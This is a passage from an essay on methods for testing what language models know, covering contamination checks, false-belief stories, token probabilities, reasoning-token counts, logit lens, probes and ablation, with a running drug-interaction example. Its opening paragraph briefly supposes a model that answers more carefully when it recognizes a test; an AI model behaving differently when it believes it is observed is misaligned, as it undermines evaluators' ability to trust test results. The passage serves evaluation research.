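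The drug test could have this problem because task A looks like a pharmacology exam and task B looks like ordinary work. If a model is more careful when it recognizes a test, its answers in task A will be better than its plans in task B, even if it uses the same drug knowledge for both. The experimenter can make the model less likely to recognize the test by putting the direct question in an ordinary message, such as one from a nurse about to hand out the evening's tablets.

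### What a model's failure to name the source can miss

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found less cause for concern. It tested 50 models on 258 common-sense reasoning experiments from 100 papers. To check for contamination, the researchers showed models without internet access the materials of published experiments and asked for the title of the paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of 175 experiments, Gemini 3 Flash for 18 and Claude Opus 4.7 for 5. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, almost never succeeded.

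The researchers then measured how closely the spelling of each recalled title matched the real one, and tested whether better recall was associated with more human-like answers. The correlations for the three models were between 0.10 and 0.12, and none was statistically significant. Wu and colleagues conclude that recognition alone does not seem to affect the models' fit to human data. However, with at most 175 experiments, a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value from slightly below zero to about 0.25, so recognition could still have a modest effect.

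A model's recall of titles is also a poor guide to what is in its training data. Test items can get into that data without their paper's title, through a file of materials, a lecture or someone else's article. A model may also have learned a study's content well but get its title wrong, and a comparison of spelling gives a low score to a correct description in other words. The equivalent in the drug test would be to ask which leaflet a warning comes from. A model could fail that question for every pair even if each warning appeared thousands of times in its training data.

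Many of Wu and colleagues' experiments ask for judgments that have no correct answer, such as how much blame someone deserves, and a model does well if it reproduces people's average ratings. Training on the paper would seldom give a model the average for each story, whereas a leaflet on nitroglycerin contains the whole answer to task A. Their result is therefore reassuring about experiments like theirs, but much less so about factual questions with public answers.

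Researchers can look for contamination in other ways, but the results depend heavily on the method. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried several methods on MMLU, a popular set of exam questions. They searched the web for 513 of the questions and flagged 13.8% because the search results contained much of the wording and the correct answer. They then hid either a wrong answer option or one word of the question and asked six models to restore it, which flagged 72.5%.

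A web search misses any text that the search engine doesn't return, so 13.8% is probably too low. The higher figure includes many words a model could guess from the rest of the sentence. Reddy M and Karmakar compare the guesses with a chance rate close to zero. That rate would be right for words drawn at random from a dictionary, but it is much too low for words in context.

They also had GPT-4o reword 100 questions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4%, as one would expect if models relied on familiar wording, but GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 58.8% to 67.7%. GPT-4o may be more accurate on questions in its own phrasing, or the rise may be due to chance. Either way, a change in score after rewording is weak evidence until someone checks that the new questions are as hard as the old ones.

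### False-belief stories as a case history

Researchers have argued for years about contamination in false-belief stories, the written counterparts of the mouse-and-cheese task. The results from 2023 and 2024 concern models that newer ones have long surpassed, but they are still the best illustration of how much results depend on the choice of test items.

In one type of story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam reads the label but can't see inside. In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99% probability as what Sam believes is in the bag. But the model might have been completing a familiar pattern.

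In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) kept most of the story's wording but changed the facts so that "chocolate" was no longer the right answer. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag with popcorn and written the false label herself. Ullman also altered a story in which Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is out. When asked where Mark thought the cat was, the model gave "basket" a probability of 99%, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

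These alterations are more informative than a change of names because they change the correct answer. A model that vaguely remembers the original item can still get a renamed version right, but the same memory leads it to the wrong answer here. In the drug test, the experimenter could keep the patient with angina but replace the nitroglycerin with a beta blocker, which doesn't have the same dangerous interaction with sildenafil. A model that recites the familiar warning would then wrongly refuse the treatment on those grounds.

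Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a good average. If a machine answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 and then fails completely on 213 × 261, we wouldn't say it has 99% mastered multiplication. The argument is persuasive when the failures form a pattern, but single failures can have trivial causes. When Ullman asked what Sam loves eating after the transparent-bag story, GPT-3.5's top answer was "popcorn". With an accidental double space in the prompt, its top answer was "chocolate".

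Kosinski's later version of the study, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), used 40 new tasks with stricter controls. Each task had one false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model passed a task only if it solved all eight stories. If each story had one question with two possible answers, a model that guessed would pass one task in 256, and a model that always gave the false-belief answer would pass none. Two models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generation passed 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 passed 75%, about the same share as six-year-olds in earlier studies.

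*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Kosinski's reply that Ullman had taken two of the 40 tasks and written eight true-belief stories that the older model failed. The stricter design already penalizes such failures because every task includes true-belief stories. It doesn't exclude every shortcut, and in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked for further controls to rule out explanations such as associative learning.

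Controls of this kind also detect a model that favours one answer. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), LLaMA2 did better than people at recognizing a faux pas, which requires noticing that the speaker didn't know something. Follow-up tests suggested that it might just tend to say that people don't know things. Similarly, a model that calls every drug pair dangerous would get a perfect score on 100 dangerous pairs.

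In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on 192 passages in which someone moves an object while another character is either watching or away. Only 14 reliably adjusted their predictions to what the character had seen. The best model was right 74.5% of the time and the average model 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people. The study left out the strongest closed models, so it didn't measure how well the best current systems do.

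Trott and colleagues chose these passages partly because researchers had written them from scratch for a 2023 study, which reduced the risk of contamination. By 2026, however, several of the models they tested were newer than the passages. The low scores suggest that any exposure to the passages in training did not help much, but if a model had scored 98%, nobody could have ruled out exposure as the reason. Whether an item is new depends on when a model's training data ends, so an item that is new to one model may have been seen by a later one.

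### How new an item has to be

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine arguments that language models lack minds, including the argument that the models' abilities break down on new problems. They point out that a false-belief story with new names might still count as contaminated, because it differs only slightly from something in the training data. A substantially different story would be safer, but they see no clear rule for how different it must be. They add that people also rely on earlier exposure, even in creative work, so it would be unfair to demand that a model solve problems unlike anything in its training data.

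I don't think a general threshold is necessary, because the required novelty depends on the rival explanation.

New wording is enough to rule out the possibility that the model is reciting a memorized sentence. To rule out a stock pattern, such as naming the place where the object was first, the researcher needs items on which the pattern gives the wrong answer. No item can rule out the possibility that the model picked up a general skill from thousands of similar problems, and none should, since people acquire skills in much the same way.

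Complete novelty is therefore a mistake in the drug test. Inventing two drugs and describing their effects in the prompt would prevent recitation, but the model could then take the facts from the prompt, and the test would no longer measure how it uses knowledge from training. Drug pairs whose danger follows from known facts are a better compromise. An experimenter with an open-weight model can also train it further on texts about invented drugs, and will then know exactly what information about them was in its training data.

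### What rewriting can change

A new version of an item may be harder than the original, or may test something different. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given this answer even when the riddle is altered to say that the mother died in the crash. People make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many answer "two", although they know it was Noah. A model that misses an alteration may therefore still have the relevant knowledge.

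Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the exact step at which models fail. They used stories about a transparent container with a false label, in which Anna is delighted to find the container and the model must choose which of two foods she loves. GPT-4 was right only 20% of the time, well below the 50% that guessing would give. The researchers then added one piece of information at a time:

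| Change to the story | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the container is transparent) | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| Anna looks at the container after reading the label | 40% |
| She also recognizes what the label says | 27% |
| She also visualizes what is inside | 56% |
| She also recognizes what is inside | 90% |

The version about recognizing the label controls for length, since it differs by only a few words from the version with 90%. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognize its contents. If so, the altered item tested common sense about seeing as well as reasoning about beliefs. The conclusion is plausible, but the last change also makes the task much easier, because a story that says Anna recognizes the contents almost states what she believes.

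Even a small rewording, made to avoid familiar phrasing, can change how both people and models answer an item. Trott and colleagues found that both were more likely to name the book's old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the".

### A procedure for building and checking items

For the drug test, a researcher could proceed as follows.

1. Ask pharmacists for dangerous pairs, including some that are rarely or never discussed together but whose danger follows from known facts about each drug. Check in separate conversations that the model knows those facts, and drop the pairs for which it doesn't.

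2. Search for each pair on the web, and in the training data itself if the developer has published it. Sort the pairs into familiar and probably new. A failed search can't prove that a pair is new, so the label should stay provisional.

3. Give every dangerous pair a safe partner by replacing one drug and leaving the rest of the question or patient history alone. Count a pair as correct only if the model gets both versions right. This exposes a model that warns about everything, as well as one that recites a warning after the drug has changed.

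4. Write several versions of each question and each patient history, and don't use the model under test to write them. Have pharmacists answer the old and new versions without knowing which is which. If a new version is harder for them too, a drop in the model's score is no sign of memorization.

5. Hide informative words in the items and see how often the model restores them. Do the same with freshly written items on similar drugs, which supply the missing estimate of how often it can guess. Only the difference between the two rates suggests memory.

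6. When the model fails an altered item, add the missing inferences one at a time, with a control sentence of the same length. For a care plan, one addition might say that the patient still carries nitroglycerin, and another that the doctor has checked the medicine list. Stop before the text states the danger, since the model would then only have to repeat it.

7. Keep the final items unpublished until testing is over, and record when each model's training data ends. Report familiar and new pairs separately. If the gap between questions and plans appears only with familiar pairs, treat recitation as the leading explanation. If it also appears with new ones, go on to check whether the two tasks are equally hard.

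## Choosing a second measure when a model only produces text

Even with drug pairs that no text discusses, a model's answers and its care plans are both text. A disagreement between them may come from how the model writes plans rather than from the information it has about the drugs. Psychologists testing people can use measures other than speech, such as sweating or reaction time.

Skin conductance is a good second measure of voice recognition only if it meets three conditions. It has to respond to the same knowledge as the spoken answer, which is whose voice is on the recording. Answering must not cause the response, so that a listener who says "not me" can still sweat. And researchers need independent evidence that the measure works, such as the experiments in which skin conductance was different for significant items while subjects stayed silent. Human measures sometimes fail these conditions.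 Mele's threshold objection was that sweating may respond to something weaker than belief, and the gaze tasks that did not replicate lacked independent support.

To validate a measure, researchers need cases in which they already know what the subject knows. Psychologists create such cases by staging mock crimes, so they know which details each participant has seen. With an open-weight model, researchers could train one copy on texts in which two invented drugs are dangerous together, and another on texts in which they are harmless. If a measure gives the same result for both copies, it does not detect knowledge of the danger.

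### Token probabilities and direct answers

The easiest second measure to obtain is the set of probabilities that the model computes before the program draws each word. The probability of "yes" after the question in task A equals the share of yeses the experimenter would get by asking many times, so it adds nothing new. To get a different measure, instead of asking a question, the experimenter has to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to two ordinary statements, such as "patients on nitroglycerin can safely take sildenafil" and the same sentence with "cannot".

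Linguists have for years tested a language model's grammar by reading the probabilities it assigns to sentences. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared this method with asking models about sentences directly. The models' answers were generally worse than the probabilities, and the two agreed less as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a direct question does not prove that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge. They also regretted that many companies restrict access to the probabilities, which makes this measure hard to use with closed models.

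*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models in 101 languages. It used 121,305 pairs of sentences that differ in one ending, such as "many details remain to be worked out" and "many details remains to be worked out". In the probability test, a model is right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In the explicit test, it is given both sentences and must reply with "1" or "2". Chen and Jumelet subtract the explicit score from the probability score and call the difference the inarticulate gap.

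In the seven languages with the most text online, the gap for Google's Gemma 3 base models fell from 0.473 at 1 billion parameters to 0.070 at 27 billion. Base models have learned to predict text but have not had the further training that makes a chat assistant. For the models with that further training, the gap fell from 0.228 to 0.038.

The smallest base model's gap of 47 percentage points probably reflects an inability to handle the instruction to reply with a number, rather than a dissociation. Since no score can exceed 100%, the model got at most about 53% of the explicit questions right, and guessing would get 50%. Someone who knows French grammar but takes the exam in a language they can't read would show the same gap. The gap also shrinks in larger models, which fits this explanation because larger models generally follow instructions better.

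The probability score also has problems. In the largest Gemma 4 model, the gap across all 101 languages was −0.062 after post-training. If a positive gap meant that a model has knowledge it can't express, this negative gap would mean that the model expresses knowledge it doesn't have. The gap turned negative because post-training lowered the probability score from 85.6% to 76.1%, but the explicit score only from 84.4% to 82.3%. Chen and Jumelet scored base models on plain text and post-trained models on sentences inside a chat format, so part of the drop may come from the format.

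The drug test would need a correction for how often people write certain phrases. "Cannot safely take" might be more probable than "can safely take" only because leaflets contain more warnings than reassurances. The experimenter can correct for this by making the same comparison with a beta blocker in place of nitroglycerin:

D = log [p(cannot | nitroglycerin) / p(can | nitroglycerin)] − log [p(cannot | beta blocker) / p(can | beta blocker)]

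Suppose "cannot" is six times as probable as "can" for nitroglycerin, and one and a half times as probable for the beta blocker. Then D is log 6 − log 1.5, or log 4, which means the odds of "cannot" over "can" are four times as high for the dangerous pair. D responds to the relevant knowledge and doesn't depend on an answer about safety, because the experimenter never asks for one. However, a memorized warning raises D as easily as it raises the score on task A, so the experimenter still needs new pairs. Comparing D in the two copies trained on invented drugs would show whether it detects what a model has learned.

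### Why response latency will not do

In the study of dissociative identity disorder, reaction times revealed recognition that the patients denied. A language model's response time is a poor counterpart because it mostly depends on how much text the model writes, on the hardware, and on how busy the service is. A standard model runs through the same number of layers, or stages of computation, for each word, whether the question is easy or hard.

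*Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* timed six services on multiple-choice questions about oral surgery. Median times ranged from 0.1 seconds for Gemini-Flash to 3.1 seconds for Gemini-Pro. GPT-4o took 0.2 seconds whether it was right or wrong. The reasoning model o3 took 2.0 seconds when right and 2.5 when wrong, probably because it wrote more reasoning before its wrong answers. In *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*, a prompt for step-by-step reasoning roughly doubled output length and raised latency from about 35 to 56 milliseconds, but latency did not predict accuracy.

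The neuroscientist Andrea Gregor de Varda avoided using processing time to compare models with people because it depends more on the hardware than on the model's effort, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Researchers have tried three other quantities as substitutes for reaction time.

### Probability margins

A person who hesitates between two answers usually takes longer. A model's counterpart of hesitation might be a narrow margin, where

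margin = log p(best answer) − log p(second-best answer).

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compared a version of this margin with the time people took on the same logic problems. In one task, people and models chose between two endings for a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…". Models had wider margins on the problems that people answered faster, even after the researchers controlled for problem type and whether the answer was right. The same held for syllogisms, but not for the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule.

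The relation was weak. The published test statistics (t = −3.39 with 655 degrees of freedom and t = −2.03 with 353) correspond to correlations of roughly −0.13 and −0.11, so margins accounted for 1–2% of the variation. The conversion is approximate because the analysis combined several models.

Margins may also match the order of human difficulties but not their size. In *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans*, Wilcox, Vani and Levy (2021) had people read sentences one word at a time by choosing between the real next word and a distractor. Earlier research had shown that choice time is a good measure of reading difficulty. GPT-2 and three other early models generally gave lower probabilities to the words that slowed people down. But when Wilcox and colleagues converted the probabilities into milliseconds, the models predicted smaller slowdowns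 at grammatical errors than people showed.

In task B, the experimenter could record the margin at the point where the plan names a drug. Suppose the model prescribes sildenafil both to the patient on nitroglycerin and to the matched patient on a beta blocker, but by a much narrower margin in the first case. Then the nitroglycerin has affected the calculation without changing the prescription. This would be a valuable finding, but the margin is a finer measure of task B rather than a separate channel, because the same probabilities determine both the margin and the prescription.

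### The number of reasoning tokens

Many researchers instead count the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda and colleagues initially compared these counts with human response times on four kinds of problem. The version published in November 2025 covered seven, ranging from arithmetic to puzzles in which the solver works out how one coloured grid becomes another.

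*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1's token counts correlated with human times at 0.57 on average within each kind of problem, and at 0.97 across the seven kinds. The lower figure is more relevant to the drug test, where all the items are of one kind, and it means that token counts account for about a third of the variation in human times. The higher figure is based on only seven averages, so the contrast between very easy sums and very hard puzzles can largely determine it.

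Later results depend heavily on the task. Hu and Wang found correlations from 0.24 to 0.91 for two OpenAI models on six tasks. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) found correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 on grid puzzles. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports that models write more reasoning about the content-moderation decisions that take people longer. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general relation for made-up words, and only o4-mini wrote more about the ones that slowed people down.

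Some of the correlation may come from how much there is to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.669 between the length of an item and the time people spent on it. It therefore removes the effect of length before comparing people with models, and the relation remains clear for one model, GPT-OSS-120B. Hu and Wang's correlations don't correct for length. In the drug test, a long patient history would take more reading and might also produce more reasoning, regardless of the model's knowledge of the drugs.

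Critics have questioned whether token counts measure effort. As Hu and Wang recount, Vankov and colleagues found that a model wrote long reasoning even for 2 + 2, and that changing its effort setting hardly affected accuracy in five of six tasks. They suspected that the model had learned to be wordy. Hu and Wang reply by comparing pairs of arithmetic conditions in which one is harder, for example because the sum involves carrying. The harder condition produced more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons, which a general habit of wordiness would not explain. Their other result, that the effort setting doesn't change how well token counts match human times, is less persuasive. The setting barely changed the token counts on arithmetic, so little change in the match could be expected.

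Another critic, Yueqing Hu, objected that the written reasoning may not represent the computation behind the answer. This is less of a problem for measuring the length of the reasoning than for interpreting its content, because the length can vary with difficulty even if the text is wrong about how the model reached its answer.

Wang's study raises a harder problem, which is how to interpret extra length. When people attempted the same grid puzzle, successful attempts lasted longer than failed ones, but among models, failed attempts had the longer reasoning. Wang had only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so the model result compares different models, not repeated attempts by one. Still, it suggests that people who take a long time are often making progress, while a model that writes at length may be stuck. If a model writes an unusually long plan for the patient on nitroglycerin, it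 may have identified the danger or lost track of the medical history.

Other factors can also change the token count. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much to run when the task included a default option, perhaps because it wrote more reasoning about the default. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test of ten models, most of which wrote more on harder problems. But when the researchers combined two problems into one question, all ten wrote substantially more or less than expected. o3-mini's reasoning tokens are reported only in multiples of 64, as *Think Fast* (2026) notes, so a small increase may not appear in the count.

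Researchers also have to validate the count separately for each model. Hu and Wang cite a study of smaller models that had learned to reason by imitating larger ones. The smaller models still wrote long reasoning, but the count's average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated.

The count also doesn't meet the requirement that the second measure have a separate origin from the answer, because the reasoning becomes part of the context for the answer. If the reasoning mentions that nitroglycerin and sildenafil interact, an experimenter who can read it learns more from that sentence than from any count.

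### Changes across layers

Each layer of a model passes its result to the next, and a final step converts the last layer's result into probabilities. The logit lens applies that same step to an earlier layer's result, which gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if it stopped there.

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, used this technique on 18 language models and two vision models. Their measures include the layer after which a model consistently prefers the correct answer and how strongly it prefers a tempting wrong answer along the way. Some questions asked for a capital when another city is much better known, as in Illinois, where the capital is Springfield but Chicago is more famous. On these questions, the medium-sized model OLMo-2 13B preferred the better-known city in its middle layers and the correct capital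 in later ones. The much smaller GPT-2 preferred the better-known city throughout, and the very large Llama-3.1 405B preferred the capital throughout.

The study covered six domains and had human data for five of them. In one experiment, people typed the names of capitals while a program recorded every keystroke, including backspaces. In another, 108 people classified animals by clicking on a category, and the researchers measured how far the mouse cursor strayed from a straight path. A person who moves towards "fish" before choosing "mammal" for a whale has shown some indecision.

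Hu and colleagues then tested whether the layer measures predicted these human measures better than the final probabilities alone, and in many cases they did. But many combinations of a model, a layer measure and a human measure explained almost none of the variation. Larger models did not always match people better, and for animals they matched people worse. Hu and colleagues reasonably reply that nobody should expect every combination to work. The drug experimenter should still choose a layer measure before seeing the results, because with so many to choose from, some will appear to work by chance.

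Of the substitutes for reaction time, this one comes closest to a separate channel. The model computes its earlier layers before it produces the word, so the experimenter can look there for signs of the danger that don't appear in the prescription. But those layers are still part of the process that produces the word, whereas sweating plays no part in producing speech. The method also requires an open-weight model, as do probes and ablation, which examine the model's internal activity more directly.

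For the drug test, the experimenter must know whether the quantity being measured rises when a model recognizes a dangerous pair. These comparisons with human times don't establish that, because a correlation across problems shows only that the quantity rises with difficulty for both people and models. Comparing the two copies trained on invented drugs would test it directly.

### Choices, bets and tool calls

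The experimenter can also have the model act. Many current models can make tool calls, in which the model writes a command in a fixed format and a program carries it out. In task B, the experimenter could provide one command that orders a drug and another that checks for interactions, then record whether the model orders sildenafil. The model can make the safe choice without writing a warning, so this test removes one rival explanation of the gap between questions and plans, which is that the model has information about the danger but tends not to mention it.

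A tool call is roughly like a child pointing at a box. In their story about the mouse, Clements and Perner accepted either pointing or speech as the child's answer and used gaze as a separate measure. Pointing is deliberate, and a model's action may likewise be only another way of answering.

Lampinen and colleagues describe how people and models had to respond differently even when making a simple choice. In the card task, people clicked on one card at a time and then on a button to continue, while the models had to write both choices as text and could not revise them. People and models made somewhat different errors, which may be partly due to how they had to respond.

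A bet can reveal how confident the model is. Suppose it may accept a bet that pays 1 point if a pair is safe and costs 4 points if the pair is dangerous. If p is the model's probability that the pair is safe, the expected gain is

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4,

which is positive only when p is above 0.8. A model that calls a pair dangerous but accepts this bet has therefore acted as if it were more than 80% sure that the pair is safe. That conclusion assumes that the model chooses so as to gain points. If the prompt tells it to do so, the bet becomes another exam question with some arithmetic added.

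A model's actions can depend on more than its knowledge of drugs. The study of nudges found that agents' choices depend on how a task presents the options, so a model might order sildenafil because the ordering system lists it first. The experimenter can check for this by rearranging the list, and by replacing nitroglycerin with the beta blocker to see whether the model's orders respond to the danger. The action should also take place in a fresh conversation. If the model has just written that the combination is dangerous, that statement can influence what it orders, so agreement between the two proves little.

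### Whether separate prompts can give separate information

A sceptic can object that a direct answer, a care plan, a bet and a tool call are all text sampled from the same model. Anything that affects the model's writing in general, such as post-training that makes it more cautious, can affect all four. Nobody has identified a kind of output that training could not shape in the same way.

If a model calls a pair dangerous, bets that it is dangerous and refuses to order it, the three responses may share a single cause, which is a strong reason not to treat their agreement as confirmation. A dissociation test, however, depends on disagreement. A general tendency towards caution would push all the responses in the same direction, so it could not by itself explain why a model warns about a pair and orders it anyway. The more serious problem for the test is that differences between the prompts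 may explain the disagreement.

Another reply is that the same parameters can give different information in response to different prompts. In separate conversations, neither answer is in the other's context, so neither can produce the other. Chen and Jumelet's results show that the outputs are not redundant. On the same sentence pairs, the largest post-trained models averaged 78.3% when scored by plain probabilities, 69.6% when they had to choose a number, and 80.6% when a short phrase in the language of the test came before each sentence.

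But two measures can differ because one of them is worse, so a difference in scores does not show that each adds information. A better test is whether the second measure predicts something that the first doesn't. Suppose the model calls 80 of the 100 pairs dangerous when asked directly. In separate conversations, it refuses the bet on 60 of these pairs and accepts it on the other 20. It then writes these plans:

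| Response to the bet | Pairs called dangerous in task A | Unsafe plans in task B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 60 | 6 (10%) |
| Accepts | 20 | 10 (50%) |

The model gives the same direct answer for all 80 pairs, so that answer cannot predict which plans will be unsafe. Its bets can predict this, so they contain information that the direct answers lack, even though both are text from the same model.

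The extra information could still come from a single degree of belief, because a bet may show whether the model is barely convinced or certain, which a yes-or-no answer hides. To test this, the experimenter should compare drug pairs that the model is about equally likely to call "dangerous" when asked directly. If accepted bets no longer correlate with unsafe plans among those pairs, the bets were only a finer measure of what the direct question measured. If they still correlate, the bets and the plans have something in common that the direct answers don't. That might be a separate belief about the drugs, or only the fact that both tasks ask the model to make a decision.

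## Using a model's internal activity as the second measure

A model's answers, bets, plans and orders are all text. With an open-weight model, experimenters can also record the numbers the model computes before it writes anything. They can use a probe to extract information from those numbers, or use ablation to switch off some of the parts that produce them and see which abilities suffer.

### Training a probe

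As a model processes a prompt, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers called activations. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, uses 3,584 of them per token in each layer. To train a probe for the drug test, a researcher runs several hundred patient histories through the model, some with a dangerous pair and some without, and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then fits a simple classifier to them, usually of the form

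p(dangerous) = logistic(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations. The fitting procedure picks the weights w and the constant b that best reproduce the researcher's labels, and it does not change the language model. A classifier with thousands of weights can memorize a few hundred labels, so only its accuracy on new histories counts.

The researcher can measure the model's internal activity at the end of the patient's history, before the model writes the first word of the plan. The plan therefore can't have caused the measured activity, which is an advantage over counting reasoning tokens.

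However, a probe learns anything that separates the labels. If nitroglycerin appears mostly in the dangerous histories, the probe can succeed by detecting its name. A balanced set of drugs prevents this. For example, verapamil, another heart drug, can slow the heart dangerously in combination with a beta blocker, but doctors do combine it with nitroglycerin:

| | Sildenafil | Verapamil |
|---|---|---|
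| Nitroglycerin | dangerous | acceptable |
| Beta blocker | acceptable | dangerous |

A probe that only adds up points for each drug name would give the two dangerous pairs the same combined score as the two acceptable pairs, because both sets contain the same four drugs. It therefore couldn't score both dangerous pairs higher than the acceptable ones. If a probe classifies all four pairs correctly, the model must have combined information about the two drugs in a pair.

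Even then, the model may not use that information. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) give an example from grammar in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. Many neurons (the individual units in a layer) may respond differently to "the key on the table" and "the keys on the table" without affecting whether the model continues with "is" or "are". A probe of those neurons could distinguish singular from plural even though the model chooses its verb by other means.

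Even information that influences a model's output may not be a belief. For example, a model completing a passage from an outdated textbook has to represent which drugs the textbook treats as safe, even if it would answer differently when asked directly.

### Comparing a probe with a model's answers

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, report an apparently large gap between a model's knowledge and its behaviour. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient messages and notes, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous, with hazards including drug interactions, allergic reactions and suicide risk. The model identified 65 of the 144 (45.1%), while a probe on one of its later layers reached an AUROC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues subtract 45.1% from 98.2% and report a gap of 53 percentage points.

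AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen hazardous message a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It measures how well the scores rank the messages across all thresholds for raising an alarm. A detection rate depends on one threshold, so the difference between the two numbers has no clear meaning.

A worked example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose that the scores of harmless messages follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that those of hazardous messages follow the same distribution shifted up by d. Then

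AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An AUROC of 98.2% requires a d of about 2.97. If the system raises an alarm only for scores above 3.09, it flags 0.1% of harmless messages and 45% of hazardous ones. A system could therefore act on everything it knows and still have both of the published figures, provided that it almost never raised a false alarm.

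Qwen flagged 40 of the 256 harmless messages, a false-alarm rate of 15.6%. In the example, a threshold of about 1.01 gives that rate, and 97% of hazardous messages score above it. Qwen detected 45.1% of the hazards, so a strict threshold doesn't explain its misses. The same formula can also put Qwen's answers on the probe's scale. Its detection and false-alarm rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.73, which is a fairer figure to compare with the probe's 0.98.

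Part of the remaining gap comes from how Basu and colleagues scored the answers. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalent advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a refined program, the model's detection rate rose to 72.9%. If false alarms had stayed at 15.6%, this rate would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.87. A program that recognizes more phrases will usually find more false alarms too, which would lower this estimate.

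The probe's score may also overstate how well it detects hazards. A physician wrote 200 of the messages, 132 of them hazardous, while only 12 of the 200 real patient messages were hazardous. A probe that only recognized which half a message came from would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. Probes also reached 0.96 at the very first layer, where the model has done little more than encode the words, which suggests that differences in vocabulary and style account for much of the score. Computing the AUROC separately within each half would keep the probe from scoring well just by recognizing a message's source.

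A gap probably remains, since 0.98 is well above 0.87. But its size is uncertain, and neither number describes a belief about a particular hazard.

### Trying to make the model use the information

If a model has knowledge that it doesn't use, strengthening the relevant activity might correct its mistakes. Basu and colleagues tried this in several ways. One set of experiments used a different model, Steerling-8B, whose computation passes through 33,732 labelled medical concepts that a researcher can turn up or down. In Qwen, they either changed features that a second network had extracted from the activations or shifted the activations in the direction that separated hazards the model had caught from those it had missed.

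| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: turn off hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: turn off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: set 20 hazard features to their level in caught cases | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: push at layer 22, highest strength tried | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: push at layer 23, highest strength tried | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

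Intervening on hazard concepts worked best when the concepts were turned off, the opposite of what one would expect if the model needed them to notice hazards. Turning off random concepts corrected even more misses, so the interventions seem to have disturbed the model in a general way. In Qwen, neither the hazard features nor random features had any effect, so we can learn little from this experiment about whether the model uses the hazard features.

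The push at layer 23 did best. At a strength of 1 it had no net benefit and did about as well as a random push, but at a strength of 5 it outperformed one. At a strength of 10 it corrected about a quarter of the misses, although Basu and colleagues had no random push to compare it with at that strength. They conclude that current methods do not reliably turn a model's internal information into correct answers.

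That conclusion seems right as practical advice, but the experiments can't show whether the model uses what the probe detects. A push may fail because the model doesn't use the information or because the researcher pushed in the wrong place. A successful push may only have made the model more likely to flag any message as hazardous, and the comparison can't rule this out because it counts corrected misses and lost detections but not new false alarms on harmless messages. The direction of the push also only partly matched the one that separates hazardous from harmless messages (their cosine similarity was 0.50, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). A more direct test would remove the direction that the probe relies on and check whether the model then detects fewer hazards.

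### Ablation as the counterpart of a lesion

Researchers can ablate parts of a language model, as Bullinaria and Chater did with their small networks. Neuropsychologists have to wait for patients whose damage happens to be informative, but a researcher with an open-weight model can choose which parts to switch off, undo the damage, and test thousands of lesions on the same model.

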